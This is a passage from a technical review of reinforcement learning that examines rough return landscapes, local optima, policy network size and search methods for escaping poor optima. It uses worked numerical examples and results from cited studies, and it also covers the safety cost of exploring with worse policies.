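5. If γe^λ is above 1, the effects grow until the gap is as large as the system allows, which takes about log(1/δ)/λ steps. By then discounting has multiplied rewards by γ^(log(1/δ)/λ), which equals δ^α with

α = −log γ / λ

The total change in the return is then at most a constant times δ^α. When α is below 1, this allows an average slope of up to that constant times δ^(α − 1), which grows without limit as δ shrinks. With the common discount factor of 0.99, α is below 1 if the gap grows by slightly more than 1% per step.

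In a numerical case adapted from one of the paper's examples, the state s starts at 0 and each step incurs a penalty of |s|. The policy's action is 2s + b, and the next state is this action clipped to [−1, 1]. With b = 0, the state stays at 0 and there is no penalty. Any other b creates a gap from 0 that doubles at every step, so λ = log 2 = 0.693, and with γ = 0.9 the exponent is α = 0.105/0.693 = 0.152.

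Setting b to 0.001 raises the total cost to 3.93, and setting it to 0.000001 still raises it to 1.38. A change 1,000 times smaller has an effect only 2.9 times smaller, which matches 1,000^0.152. The total cost rises steeply on both sides of the best policy at every scale. With a gain of 0.5 instead of 2, the gap would shrink and the steepness would be limited.

The theorem only limits how rough the landscape can be. If every state has the same reward, the landscape is flat however chaotic the system is. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured roughness. They perturbed a policy with Gaussian noise of width σ and plotted the variance of the return against σ, both on logarithmic scales. A smooth landscape gives a line with a slope of about 2. They measured a slope of 1.98 for a pendulum. For the acrobot, a chaotic double pendulum, they estimated α at 0.43, and its landscape became rougher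 as they raised the discount factor.

This roughness is a property of the landscape, so more runs won't remove it. It may produce small false peaks at every scale, where a search with tiny steps would stop. It is easy to mistake for sampling noise because both give neighbouring policies erratic scores. Running the same policy again can tell them apart, since its score changes only if there is sampling noise.

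The smoothness that Ilyas and colleagues found with enough data is probably due partly to their random policies, which blur the landscape. Wang and colleagues switched the randomness off when they measured returns. They warn that policies usually become less random during training, which can make the landscape rough again. Keeping policies random may help, but Ahmed and colleagues found that the effect depends on the task ("Which search methods escape local optima, and at what cost?").

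Real runs also have a finite number of steps, and Wang and colleagues note that the return then always has a gradient if the dynamics are smooth. That gradient may still be useless. In the example above, the return over the first 20 steps has a slope of about 159,000 beside b = 0, but that slope holds only within two millionths of zero.

Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues (2022) found the same difficulty with a simulated humanoid in *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation*. They varied one weight of a trained policy and measured its performance over 1,000 steps. The curve was jagged, with many jumps, and the gradient computed through the simulator had a norm of more than a million. The common practice of ending a run as soon as the humanoid falls adds more jumps.

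Their method simulates only 32 steps at a time and uses a critic to estimate the reward after that, which made the curve much smoother. But the search is then maximizing an approximation of the return again, so it could stop at a false peak in the critic's estimates where the true return is still rising.

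## Do more parameters make local optima less of a problem?

Researchers who train large networks often worry less about local optima than engineers who tune a few gains do. Their main reason is an argument about saddle points.

### Saddles and spare parameters

At the top of a smooth peak, the landscape curves downwards in every direction. Suppose that wherever the slope is zero, each of d perpendicular directions is equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others. A point with zero slope is then a local optimum with probability 2⁻ᵈ, which is one in four for two parameters and about one in a million for 20. The rest are saddles or, mainly when d is small, the bottoms of valleys, and a search can climb higher from either.

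Dauphin and others made a more careful version of this argument in 2014. In the random landscapes they used as a model, higher points with zero slope have a smaller share of directions leading upward. Low points with zero slope are therefore nearly always saddles, and local optima are almost as high as the global one. Their experiments with small image classifiers fitted this pattern. They also warned that the ground around a saddle can be so flat that the search slows down and seems to have reached an optimum.

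But a search can still end at a local optimum even when nearly all points of zero slope are saddles. One example is a landscape that adds up one wavy curve per parameter, each with three peaks and three troughs. With 20 parameters, only about one in a million points of zero slope is a local optimum, as the coin-flip argument predicts. There are still 3²⁰ local optima, or about 3.5 billion, and a hill climber that runs long enough ends at one of them because it can leave a saddle but not a peak. More parameters help only if the real landscape is more like Dauphin's random ones than like this one.

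The other argument is that spare parameters open paths around barriers. Suppose a network has a hidden unit whose outgoing weight is zero. The search can change the unit's incoming weights without affecting the return, until the unit happens to respond to something useful, such as an obstacle ahead. Raising the outgoing weight may then improve the policy immediately, whereas a smaller network without the unit might have to get worse before it could improve. But the gradient for the incoming weights is zero while the outgoing weight is zero, so only random changes can move them.

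### Traps that lie in the task

These arguments come from supervised learning, in which a network learns from a fixed set of examples with known answers. An image classifier that mistakes every cat for a dog is still trained on pictures of cats, and each one pushes its weights towards the right answer. But a policy collects its own data, so if it never takes a detour, it gets no data about detours, however many parameters it has.

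The example of the robot crossing a room shows that extra parameters can be useless even with perfect data. With the heavy penalty, standing still was a local optimum. A network with a million weights could choose the speed and the detour instead. But if small changes in the weights produce only small changes in these two numbers, each of the many weight settings that make the robot stand still is also a local optimum.

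Extra parameters can remove a local optimum if they make new behaviour possible. The agent that took two steps escaped its local optimum once it could see its first move. The new parameters helped only because they let the agent use that information.

Sparse rewards cause a similar problem. In the DeepSea task from *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, an agent moves down a 12 × 12 grid and earns a reward only if it takes the right action at all 12 steps. A policy that chooses at random has a 1 in 4,096 chance of succeeding. The network had 2,626 parameters, but the odds would be the same with two million. The researchers repeatedly changed which actions were right. A genetic algorithm, which mutates a collection of policies and keeps the best, found the new path after 11% of the changes. A version that also rewarded unusual behaviour, using a network of the same size, found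 it after 57%.

### How small can a safe policy be?

Mania, Guy and Recht showed in 2018 that simulated robots can walk without a neural network. Their policies multiply the sensor readings by a matrix, and the search perturbs the matrix at random, much as ES does. The method was competitive with the neural network methods of the time, but its results varied widely between random seeds, and some of the humanoids had odd gaits. Evidently, a search can still end at very different policies even when the policies are this simple. Simple policies can also have many parameters, since a matrix for a humanoid with hundreds of sensor readings has thousands of entries.

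In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) trained policy networks of different sizes to balance a pole on a cart and to control a quadrotor drone. Each network had two hidden layers of equal width, with 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 units per layer. The quadrotor has 12 state variables and four rotors, so its networks ranged from about 44 to 1,604 parameters.

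The method uses ES to search for a policy, with penalties for breaking safety limits, and then checks the policy with a statistical test. The test draws random scenarios, each with a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. If the policy breaks a safety limit or misses its guaranteed return in one of them, that scenario joins the training set and the search resumes. A policy passes if, with 99% confidence, it fails in at most 1% of scenarios. The program then enlarges the region of starting states and repeats the process until it can't verify a larger one.

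Width made little difference on the cart. Networks of all five widths passed at both 50 and 100 actions a second, with similar returns and safe regions. On the quadrotor, the network with two units per layer failed at both rates, and the one with four passed only at 100 actions a second. All the wider networks passed. In ten attempts on each task, a safe version of SAC produced one passing policy on the cart and none on the quadrotor, even though its test was easier, covering only the safety limits and the initial region.

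Local optima probably didn't cause the narrowest networks to fail. A layer of two units passes on only two numbers, while a quadrotor has to control its height, roll, pitch and yaw. Four units are enough to avoid that bottleneck, so the mixed result at that width is harder to explain. It may have been chance, because Cao and colleagues trained only one policy per setting.

Adding a fixed linear controller to the network's output let networks of every width, including the narrowest, pass the test in simulation. This suggests that a tiny network is enough if something else supplies the basic behaviour. On a real quadrotor, however, the combined policy crashed at both control rates, while the ES policy without the linear controller completed the course. Cao and colleagues blame the linear controller, which relied on an inaccurate model of the quadrotor, an error that the simulation test did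 not catch.

Among the quadrotor networks that passed, the wider ones tended to have smaller verified regions. Extra width therefore helped up to a point, then seemed to make the search harder. Cao and colleagues attribute this to gradients being harder to estimate in more dimensions.

### What extra dimensions cost

ES estimates the gradient from random directions, and most random directions in a large space have little to do with the slope. On a plain slope with noise-free scores, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about

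1 / √(1 + (d + 1)/n)

where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of random directions tried. A cosine of 1 means that the two are parallel, and 0 that they are perpendicular. With 256 directions, it is 0.92 for 44 parameters, 0.37 for 1,604 and 0.015 for 1.1 million. In the largest case, almost the whole step is random movement.

Random movement does no harm in directions where the landscape is flat, since the small useful part of each step still leads uphill. In directions where the landscape is curved or rippled, each random step also loses some return. The difficulty of the search should therefore depend on the number of directions in which the return changes, which may be much smaller than the number of parameters.

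*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* tests this with an artificial landscape that always has 128 parameters. The first two parameters determine a few broad peaks. A ripple added to k of the parameters, including those two, creates many small local optima. The other parameters don't affect the score. The table shows how many searches, out of 24, ended at the highest peak.

| Method | Ripple | k = 2 | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 32 | k = 128 |
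|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES | Shallow | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| ES | Deep | 24 | 24 | 24 | 17 | 0 |
| Genetic algorithm | Shallow | 24 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Genetic algorithm | Deep | 24 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With k = 2, the 126 parameters without a ripple did no harm. As k grew, the genetic algorithm failed first, because a mutation changes every parameter and each one with a ripple lowers the mutant's score. With enough ripples, even the best mutant scores below its parent. ES does better because all its perturbed copies lose a similar amount, so their ranking still indicates which direction improves the score.

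The extra ripples add no barrier between the starting point and the highest peak. They only make random steps less likely to improve the score, so the experiment shows how added dimensions can stop a search without blocking its path. This may explain how ES could train a policy with 1.1 million parameters in the same study, although nobody measured how many directions mattered there. Language models are a more extreme case ("Do language models get stuck in the same ways?").

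### Steering a large robot policy

Some robot policies produce actions by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. A designer can improve such a policy without changing its weights by training a second network, the steering actor, to choose the noise. *LoRN* (Liu, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to this method as the noise contains more numbers. Its smallest policy takes 28 random numbers, and its largest, which predicts video together with actions, takes 506,880 for the video alone.

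An actor that sets every number separately must search a space of that size. If its last hidden layer had 512 units, its output layer would need about 260 million weights. Liu and colleagues report that existing steering methods gave no consistent improvement on the video noise.

Their own method, LoRN (low-rank noise steering), has the actor choose only r numbers, usually 32. A fixed random matrix P with N rows and r columns spreads them over the full noise vector:

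z = √(1 − s²) · ε + s · √N · Pu/‖u‖

Here u is the actor's output, N is the size of the noise, ε is fresh random noise, and s is the strength of the steering, between 0 and 1. The weights keep z at about the same length as ordinary noise. Steering the video noise this way raised average success from 43% to 69% over ten combinations of model and task. An older method, which steers the action noise, reached 50%.

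A small r can be enough because a random subspace is likely to contain some useful noise. If a share p of all noise vectors would improve the robot's next actions, the probability that the subspace contains none of them is at most (1 − p)ʳ. For p = 20% and r = 32, the bound is 0.08%, and N doesn't appear in the formula. Liu and colleagues didn't measure p on their robots, and training may not find the useful noise even if the subspace contains it.

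They also varied r on the largest model. For putting a marker in a mug, average success was 9% at r = 4, 33% at r = 16, 43% at r = 32 and 39% at r = 256. For putting a mustard bottle in a bin, average success rose from 41% at r = 4 to 57% at r = 16, then stayed almost level. Too few dimensions clearly limited the actor, and more than 32 brought no consistent gain.

These experiments don't prove that dimension alone caused the older methods to fail. The largest policy failed when Liu and colleagues scaled its noise to more than about 5% above or below its usual length. The standard method produced video noise at 0.003 times the usual length and never succeeded. Two other rules that produced noise of the wrong length also never succeeded, even though the actor controlled only 32 numbers. On the same model's action noise, an actor that set all 256 numbers did slightly better than one that set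 eight. A fair test of dimension would let an actor control the full video noise while keeping its length correct.

### How far can a policy move before it fails?

A large network may give a search more routes to a good policy, but the policy it finds can still be fragile. Neighbourhood width measures this. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* computes it as follows:

1. Take a trained policy that solves its task, meaning that it achieves at least half of the best method's improvement over an untrained network.
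2. Add random noise to each block of weights, scaled so that its length is a fraction ε of the length of that block.
3. Make 64 such copies and count how many still solve the task.
4. Repeat with values of ε from 0.001 to 3, and find the value at which half the copies fail.

A width of 0.1 means that half the copies fail when every block of weights moves by 10% of its length. The researchers left out policies that hadn't solved their task, because a useless policy surrounded by equally useless ones would appear to have a very wide neighbourhood.

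The experiments compared ES and a genetic algorithm with PPO on policies with 371 to 1,128,256 parameters. The table gives each method's width divided by PPO's.

| Task | Parameters | ES | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 371 | 2.7 | 0.32 |
| Cart-pole | 386 | 34 | 15 |
| Acrobot | 435 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| MiniGrid navigation | 7,758 | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| Half-cheetah | 19,590 | 1.3 to 1.8 | 1.1 to 1.4 |
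| Kinetix physics puzzles | 1,128,256 | 1.3 | 0.85 |

ES probably finds wider neighbourhoods because narrow peaks score badly on the blurred landscape it climbs. The genetic algorithm did poorly on the mountain car because its mutations had shrunk almost to nothing by the second half of training, so it was no longer testing whether its policies could tolerate changes.

The advantage of ES was smallest on the two largest networks, but this doesn't show that size was the reason, because the tasks and the type of hidden unit were also different. The different hidden units led the researchers to measure robustness differently, by adding equal noise to every weight and checking how often the chosen action changed. When they measured the loss of return on Kinetix directly, ES and PPO were about equally robust. At the noise level that ES uses in training there, 6% of perturbed ES policies and 7%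 of perturbed PPO policies failed a puzzle they had solved without the noise, compared with 28% for the genetic algorithm.

Random noise might be an unfair test of PPO, which doesn't move at random, so the researchers also moved each policy along the path it took while learning its next task. PPO's neighbourhood was just as narrow in that direction. This is consistent with the cliffs that Sullivan and colleagues found along single gradients, because the path adds up many updates.

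A wide neighbourhood also doesn't guarantee that a search can leave a bad policy. In some tests, the researchers repeatedly reversed the meaning of the actions. On the acrobot and the mountain car, ES learned one version and never the other. After each reversal, nearly all the perturbed copies of its policy scored the same, so ES had no direction to follow. The genetic algorithm learned both versions but forgot each one when it learned the other. On the half-cheetah, PPO and its variants reached higher returns than ES, probably because the best gaits lie on narrow peaks.

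The study is about continual learning, which means learning a series of tasks without losing the ability to learn or forgetting too much. None of its tasks has a safety constraint. A policy that reaches its goal dangerously could have a wide neighbourhood, and a policy that keeps half its return after a small change might still hit someone. A safety version of the measure would count the changed copies that stay within the safety limits.

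### Small and large parameter spaces compared

Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues (2018), in *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers*, describe the choice of policy as a trade-off between what it can express and how easily a search can explore it. If J* is the best return that any policy could achieve, and θ̂ is the setting that the search finds, the total shortfall has two parts:

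J* − J(θ̂) = [J* − max J(θ)] + [max J(θ) − J(θ̂)]

The first bracket is the return lost because the policy can't represent better behaviour. The second is the return lost because the search didn't find the best available parameters. If a larger network can represent every policy a smaller one can, using it never increases the first bracket, but it can increase or decrease the second.

In one of the survey's examples, engineers designed a policy with only four parameters for getting a robot to take hold of a ball, and tuned it in 672 trials. With so few parameters, a designer with a simulator can also check the result against a coarse grid of parameter values. But as Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues point out, nobody knows how much more reward a less restricted policy could have obtained, and the design is of little use for other tasks.

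With a million parameters, the first bracket is likely to be small, but a grid search is impossible, so the second bracket is unknown. A designer can only compare the results of different searches, which may all have missed the same better policy. Searching also takes more computation, although the amount depends on the method as well as the number of parameters. Even for their small networks, Cao and colleagues used up to 1,000 processor cores, and training for the quadrotor could take more than ten hours.

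Training networks of several sizes can help separate the two kinds of loss. If a tiny network fails and a slightly larger one succeeds from several random starts, the tiny one probably couldn't represent the solution. If results get worse again as the network grows, the search may need more samples or fewer dimensions. If every size ends with the same behaviour, such as a robot that won't move, the trap probably lies in the task, and a larger network is unlikely to remove it.

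## Which search methods escape local optima, and at what cost?

A search can leave a local optimum only by restarting elsewhere, temporarily accepting worse policies, jumping to a distant policy, or optimizing something other than the return. All of these methods require extra runs, many of which use policies worse than the one the search had already found.

### Starting again

The simplest method runs the whole search from k random starting points and keeps the best result. The starting points that lead to a given optimum form its basin. If a share q of random starts lies in the basin of a good policy, the probability that at least one of k independent searches finds it is

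1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each independent search succeeds with probability q = 0.2, at least one of ten succeeds with a probability of 89%. With q = 0.01, a designer needs 299 searches for a 95% chance of at least one success. For small q, the number needed for this chance is about 3/q.

In the grid world where Ahmed and colleagues computed exact gradients, about three quarters of the starts reached the better policy, so at least one of three searches from random starts would reach it 98% of the time. For the robot that has to cross a room, the good basin contains every start with a detour of at least 0.6, which is 40% of the square of possible policies, so six searches give a 95% chance of success. But q, the chance that one random start lands in the good basin, can shrink quickly as parameters are added. If the good basin covers half the range of each of 20 parameters, q is about one in a million.

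Nobody knows in advance what fraction q of starts lie in the best basin, and agreement between searches is weak evidence that no better policy exists. Suppose 30 searches all end at the same policy. The chance that all 30 would miss a better basin is 4% if that basin contains 10% of starts, and 74% if it contains 1%.

Restarts can all end in the same local optimum. In *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train agents on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine shoots fish and has to surface for air. They ran five batches of eight random seeds, with 10 million steps for each agent. All 40 agents patrolled near the sea floor, although better policies exist just below the surface. If the runs were independent, then q, the chance that a single run finds a better policy, is below about 7%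 for those settings, with 95% confidence.

### Accepting worse steps

Simulated annealing is hill climbing that sometimes keeps a change for the worse.

1. Make a small random change to the policy and measure the return.
2. If the return rose, keep the change.
3. If the return fell by an amount Δ, keep the change anyway with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is called the temperature.
4. Lower T a little and repeat.

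Annealing moves almost at random at a high temperature and acts as an ordinary hill climber at a temperature near zero. The robot with the light penalty (C = 5), for example, has settled on driving into the obstacle at full speed. With steps of 0.1, the search has to lengthen the detour five times, losing 0.4 each time, before a sixth step clears the obstacle. If the search proposes those steps in order, the probability that it accepts all five losses is e⁻², or 14%, at T = 1 and about two in a billion at T = 0.1. Going back is harder, because the first step from the safe policy into the obstacle loses 4.6, which the search accepts only 1% of the time at T = 1. Annealing therefore tends to end up at the better optimum if it cools slowly enough.

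Cooling slowly enough can take a very large number of steps. In 1988 Bruce Hajek proved that annealing over a finite set of options settles on the best one if the temperature at step t is D/log t, where D is at least the depth of the deepest trap. The robot's trap has a depth of 2, so reaching T = 0.1 on this schedule takes e²⁰ steps, or about 485 million. Designers who cool faster lose the guarantee. The theorem also assumes exact scores, whereas a policy's measured return is usually noisy.

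### Climbing a blurred landscape

Evolution strategies climb the average return of a cloud of perturbed policies, so they can pass over a trap that is much narrower than the cloud. They can pass over a narrow good solution in the same way. If a peak has the shape of a Gaussian bell with height h and width s, and the noise has width σ, the blurred peak has a height of

h · (s² / (s² + σ²))^(n/2)

where n is the number of parameters that affect the return there. Suppose one peak has a height of 10 and a width of 0.05, another has a height of 6 and a width of 0.5, and σ is 0.2. With one parameter, the blurred heights are 2.4 and 5.6, so the lower peak now looks better. With ten parameters, the narrow peak has practically vanished, while the broad one still has a height of 2.9.

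This helps if a higher peak lies beyond the narrow one, but hurts if the best policy was on the narrow peak. A designer concerned with safety may not mind the loss, since a policy on a narrow peak has a small neighbourhood width and is therefore fragile.

ES normally keeps the shape of the cloud fixed. Covariance matrix adaptation (CMA-ES) learns it during the search:

1. Draw a batch of policies from a Gaussian cloud with centre m, overall width σ and a covariance matrix, which determines how far the cloud stretches in each direction.
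2. Run the policies and rank them by return.
3. Move m to a weighted average of the best ones.
4. Stretch the cloud in directions where recent steps succeeded. Increase σ if successive steps point the same way, and reduce it if they cancel out.

CMA-ES uses only the ranks of policies, so a disastrous policy counts no more than any other policy in last place. Its cloud of sampled policies can also stretch along a ridge, which helps on a crease such as the one where the drone's two clearances were equal. But stretching doesn't guarantee an escape from a broad trap. The cloud shrinks as it settles on a peak, so designers often restart with a larger batch.

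The matrix also takes a lot of memory, since n parameters require n(n + 1)/2 numbers, or 5,050 for 100 parameters and about 12.5 million for 5,000. Versions for neural networks usually simplify the matrix. Some keep only one width per parameter, so they can't represent a diagonal ridge.

### Making the policy more random

An entropy bonus pays the agent for being unpredictable. The entropy of a policy in situation s is

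H(s) = −Σₐ π(a | s) · log π(a | s)

which is zero if the policy always takes the same action and largest if all actions are equally likely. The designer adds τ · H(s) to the reward at each step, where τ is a fixed weight or one that shrinks during training.

In Ahmed and colleagues' grid world, a shrinking bonus reduced the share of starts that ended at the worse policy from about 25% to zero. Since the gradients were exact, the bonus must have helped by changing the landscape. Without the bonus, none of the random directions they tried from the worse policy led upwards, but with it many did. When they also made the policies more random, the valley on the straight line between the two solutions disappeared, and the height rose steadily from the worse one to the better one.

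The bonus has to shrink because it also changes which policy is best. Suppose an agent makes a single choice between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0. With a bonus of weight τ, the best policy takes the worse action with probability 1/(1 + e^(1/τ)). For τ = 0.2 that is 0.7%, or about one decision in 150, which matters if the worse action causes a collision.

Ahmed and colleagues varied the randomness of policies for simulated robots by changing the standard deviation of the noise in the actions. For the hopper and the walker, the more random policies learned faster and ended with two to eight times the return of policies trained with a standard deviation of 0.1. They also tolerated learning rates up to ten times as large. For the half-cheetah, every noise level led to a similar final return, and the landscape around the solutions hardly changed. Each setting had only five random seeds,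 so the general pattern is better supported than the exact ratios.

Noise in the actions also has a weakness as a way of exploring. An agent that draws fresh noise at every step jitters around its usual behaviour and seldom carries out a different plan from beginning to end. Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017), in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, perturbed the network instead:

1. At the start of a run, add Gaussian noise to the parameters and keep it fixed until the run ends.
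2. Record the run, then use it to train the unperturbed network.
3. Compare the actions of the perturbed and unperturbed policies. If they differ too little, increase the noise, and otherwise reduce it.

A perturbed policy without other noise takes the same action every time it is in the same situation, so it can follow an unusual plan consistently. Unlike ES, the method still learns from individual steps through the usual gradients.

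Plappert and colleagues added parameter noise to three standard training methods. On the half-cheetah, runs with action noise or no noise quickly converged to a local optimum in which the robot flipped onto its back and wriggled forward. Runs with parameter noise started the same way but escaped this optimum and reached much higher returns. This fits the finding that more action noise barely helped that robot, although the two experiments used different training methods.

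Five other tasks gave the agent no reward until it had made significant progress. Among agents trained with a method called DDPG, only those with parameter noise solved the cart-pole swing-up and the mountain car. An inverted double pendulum was easy even without noise, and no agent learned the other two tasks. Parameter noise also failed on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

An agent trained with parameter noise on 40 million frames per game beat published results for evolution strategies, which used a billion frames, in 15 of 21 Atari games. Plappert and colleagues warn that parameter noise doesn't guarantee better exploration and that designers should test it for each task.

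### Why trust regions don't help

PPO is so widely used that a reader might expect it to have an answer to local optima. Its predecessor TRPO maximises the surrogate objective subject to a limit on how far the policy may change in one update:

average over situations of KL(π_old ‖ π_new) ≤ δ

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and its limit, δ, is typically 0.01. PPO replaces this limit with clipping, so the objective stops increasing once an action that turned out well is about 20% more likely than before, or one that turned out badly is about 20% less likely.

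Both rules limit step length, which protects against cliffs. Suppose the robot drives at full speed under the light penalty and draws its detour from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. With δ = 0.01, one update can shift the average detour by at most 0.014, so a search at an average detour of 0.78 can't land in the obstacle in one update. It can also measure the slope again after each step. The comparison of PPO with A2C in "What do the landscapes of neural network policies look like?" gave some preliminary support for the claim that limiting step length protects against cliffs.

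The same limit does not help a search leave the wrong basin, because short steps can take a policy far only if each one raises the average return. If the robot's average detour starts at zero, increasing it lowers the average return until the detour reaches about 0.42. The search would need to make 30 updates that lower the return before further updates raised it, and nothing in a trust region would cause it to make even the first.

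### Rewarding difference instead of progress

Novelty search ignores the reward during the search and looks for behaviour it hasn't seen before. The designer chooses a short description b of what a policy does, such as the robot's final position. An archive stores the descriptions of earlier policies, and a policy's novelty is its average distance to the k nearest descriptions in the archive:

N(θ) = (1/k) · Σⱼ ‖b(θ) − bⱼ‖

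The search then favours policies with high novelty. As it revisits a region, the archive fills up there and the region's novelty falls, so the search stops favouring a dead end once several policies have ended in it.

The best-known early test of novelty search, from 2011, used a simulated robot in a maze. The reward-driven search it was compared with rewarded the robot for finishing close to the goal, so dead ends near the goal were local optima. In the harder of two mazes, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, reward-driven search succeeded in three, and the same search with random scores succeeded in four. In the easier maze, novelty search and reward-driven search always succeeded, but reward-driven search needed about three times as many trials.

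Novelty search depended heavily on the maze's outer walls. When the experimenters opened the maze, so that the robot could wander into the empty space outside, novelty search succeeded in only five of 100 runs, against two for the reward-driven search. Outside the maze, the robot could endlessly reach positions that counted as novel without getting closer to the goal. Novelty search works best when the task limits how many different things a policy can do.

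Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to neural networks by changing what ES climbs. Their search keeps several policies, usually picks a novel one to work on, and updates it by

θ ← θ + α · (1/(nσ)) · Σᵢ [w · Fᵢ + (1 − w) · Nᵢ] · εᵢ

Here Fᵢ and Nᵢ are the return and the novelty of perturbed copy i, converted to ranks so that their units don't matter. With w = 1 the method is ordinary ES, and with w = 0 it is pure novelty search. Conti and colleagues also tested an equal mix and an adaptive version, which starts at w = 1, lowers w while the return stagnates, and raises it when the return improves.

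One test placed a simulated humanoid in front of a three-sided enclosure and rewarded it for the distance it travelled forward. Evolution strategies (ES) walked into the enclosure and got stuck in all ten runs. The versions that rewarded novelty got around it, and the adaptive one travelled furthest. Like ES, the adaptive version entered the enclosure at first, but it came out after w, its weight on reward, had fallen. Without the enclosure, ES did better than pure novelty search and the equal mix of reward and novelty, and about as well as the adaptive version.

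They then tried 12 Atari games. The table shows the median score over five runs for six of them.

| Game | Was ES stuck? | ES | Novelty only | Equal mix | Adaptive mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | Yes | 367 | 250 | 2,979 | 3,785 |
| Seaquest | Yes | 960 | 1,045 | 2,330 | 960 |
| Freeway | Yes | 31.1 | 22.8 | 32.3 | 32.9 |
| Alien | No | 3,284 | 1,125 | 2,186 | 4,846 |
| Gravitar | No | 1,129 | 528 | 733 | 1,141 |
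| Zaxxon | No | 9,885 | 1,762 | 6,723 | 7,303 |

The equal mix of reward and novelty beat ES in all five games where ES had seemed stuck, though sometimes only slightly. It did worse in six of the other seven games, and in the seventh, Montezuma's Revenge, every version scored zero. Seeking novelty therefore lowers scores when there is no local optimum to escape.

In Seaquest, ES dived to the bottom, shot fish and never came up for air. Surfacing means giving up points for a while, but it lets the game continue. The adaptive version got stuck in the same way because it changed w by only 0.05 every 50 generations, so w could fall no lower than 0.8 over 200 generations. When Conti and colleagues let w change every ten generations, the adaptive version matched the equal mix. They note that Salimans and colleagues hadn't encountered this problem with their own ES settings, so a search may get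 stuck at even a clear local optimum only under some settings.

The Atari results also relied on information that a designer may not have. The policies took only the screen as input, but the search measured novelty from the game's internal memory, which records the position of every object.

Deceptive mazes can trap searches over both very small and very large policies. *BEACON* (2024) used a policy with eight parameters to steer a ball through a maze. Its novelty search uses a statistical model to choose each trial, as Bayesian optimisation does, and was the only method tested that solved the maze in every repetition. *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017) used a network with more than four million parameters that took an image of the maze as input. A genetic algorithm that followed the reward got stuck in a dead end, but the same algorithm reached the goal when it selected for novelty instead.

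### Keeping an archive of different policies

Quality-diversity methods look for a collection of policies that behave differently and are each good of their kind. The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, from 2015:

1. Divide the space of behaviour descriptions into cells.
2. Take a policy from the archive and change it at random.
3. Run the new policy, and measure its return and its behaviour.
4. Store it in the cell for that behaviour if the cell is empty or contains a policy with a lower return.

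A policy competes only with policies that behave like it, so the archive keeps poor policies that could lead to better ones. Suppose the archive for the robot has one cell for each tenth of the range of detours. Under the light penalty, a full-speed policy with a detour of 0.5 returns 3, and a hill climber would discard it for the one with no detour, which returns 5. The archive keeps both because they fall in different cells. Increasing the first policy's detour by 0.1 then clears the obstacle and raises the return to 7.6.

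Describing behaviour in more detail requires a larger archive. With ten divisions for each measure of behaviour, two measures give 100 cells and four give 10,000, and each cell may hold a whole neural network. Later methods make better use of each trial. *AutoQD* (2025) describes CMA-MAE, which runs several copies of CMA-ES in parallel and ranks policies by how much they improve the archive. *Structure-Conditioned Actor-Critic Branches for Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other methods that refine the archived policies with policy gradients.

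Hedayatian and colleagues do without an archive. Their method, RePPO, trains a small group of policies together and is based on the objective

Σᵢ fᵢ − Σᵢ﹤ⱼ √(fᵢ fⱼ) · exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / ℓ²)

where fᵢ is the return of policy i, bᵢ describes its behaviour, and ℓ sets how far apart two policies must be to count as different. Two identical policies that each return 100 score 200 − 100 = 100, the same as one of them alone. Each policy then has two ways to raise the total, by performing better or by moving away from good policies that behave like it.

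If the formula is taken literally, four policies with equal returns and almost identical behaviour can each raise the total by lowering their own return. Hedayatian and colleagues found that this incentive destabilised training and led to degenerate behaviour that was hard to undo. RePPO therefore always gives the task reward its full weight and adds only a limited push towards different behaviour.

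In Seaquest, RePPO used the same number of steps as the eight separate PPO agents that had all stayed near the sea floor. In four of five repetitions, its best policy stayed just below the surface and outscored all eight of them. An archive-based method with 1,000 cells and a similar number of steps didn't find this strategy, and all its competent policies stayed deep. RePPO's diversity didn't lead to a better optimum on four simulated robots, where its best policies were only about as good as those from separate PPO runs and its average policy was somewhat worse.

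All these methods depend on how behaviour is described. In Seaquest, the description recorded the submarine's position, which happened to distinguish the good strategy from the bad one. If the description contains only a robot's final position, a run that hit a pedestrian on the way can have the same description as one that didn't.

### What escaping costs in safety

Nearly every method above has to run policies that are worse than the current one. This takes only computing time in a simulator, but on a real machine the worse policies may do damage. If the robot starts again from random policies, 60% of them hit the obstacle in their first run. If it uses annealing to escape the collision in steps of 0.1, it crashes at full speed in every run until the detour reaches 0.6. Archive methods keep such policies by design and use them to produce more. A learner that is allowed to run only certified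 policies can't use these methods freely, and may be confined to one piece of a disconnected safe set.

Training in simulation avoids the damage but depends on an accurate simulator. The combined quadrotor policy in the previous section passed its tests in simulation and then crashed.

Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2022), in *Exploring Safer Behaviors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to use exploration to make policies safer. They argue that constrained methods explore too little and so end at poor policies. Their Safety-Oriented Search leaves PPO to maximise the reward and periodically looks for a safer policy nearby:

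1. During training, store the situations in which the agent incurred a safety cost.
2. Copy the current policy several times and add Gaussian noise to each copy. Divide the noise on each weight by how strongly that weight affects the actions in the stored situations, so that the copies behave a little differently there without falling apart.
3. Run the copies, and keep those with at least as much reward and no more cost than the original.
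4. Check the survivors and the original against written rules, such as "if an obstacle is too close in front, turn or reverse". Continue training from the policy that breaks the rules least often.

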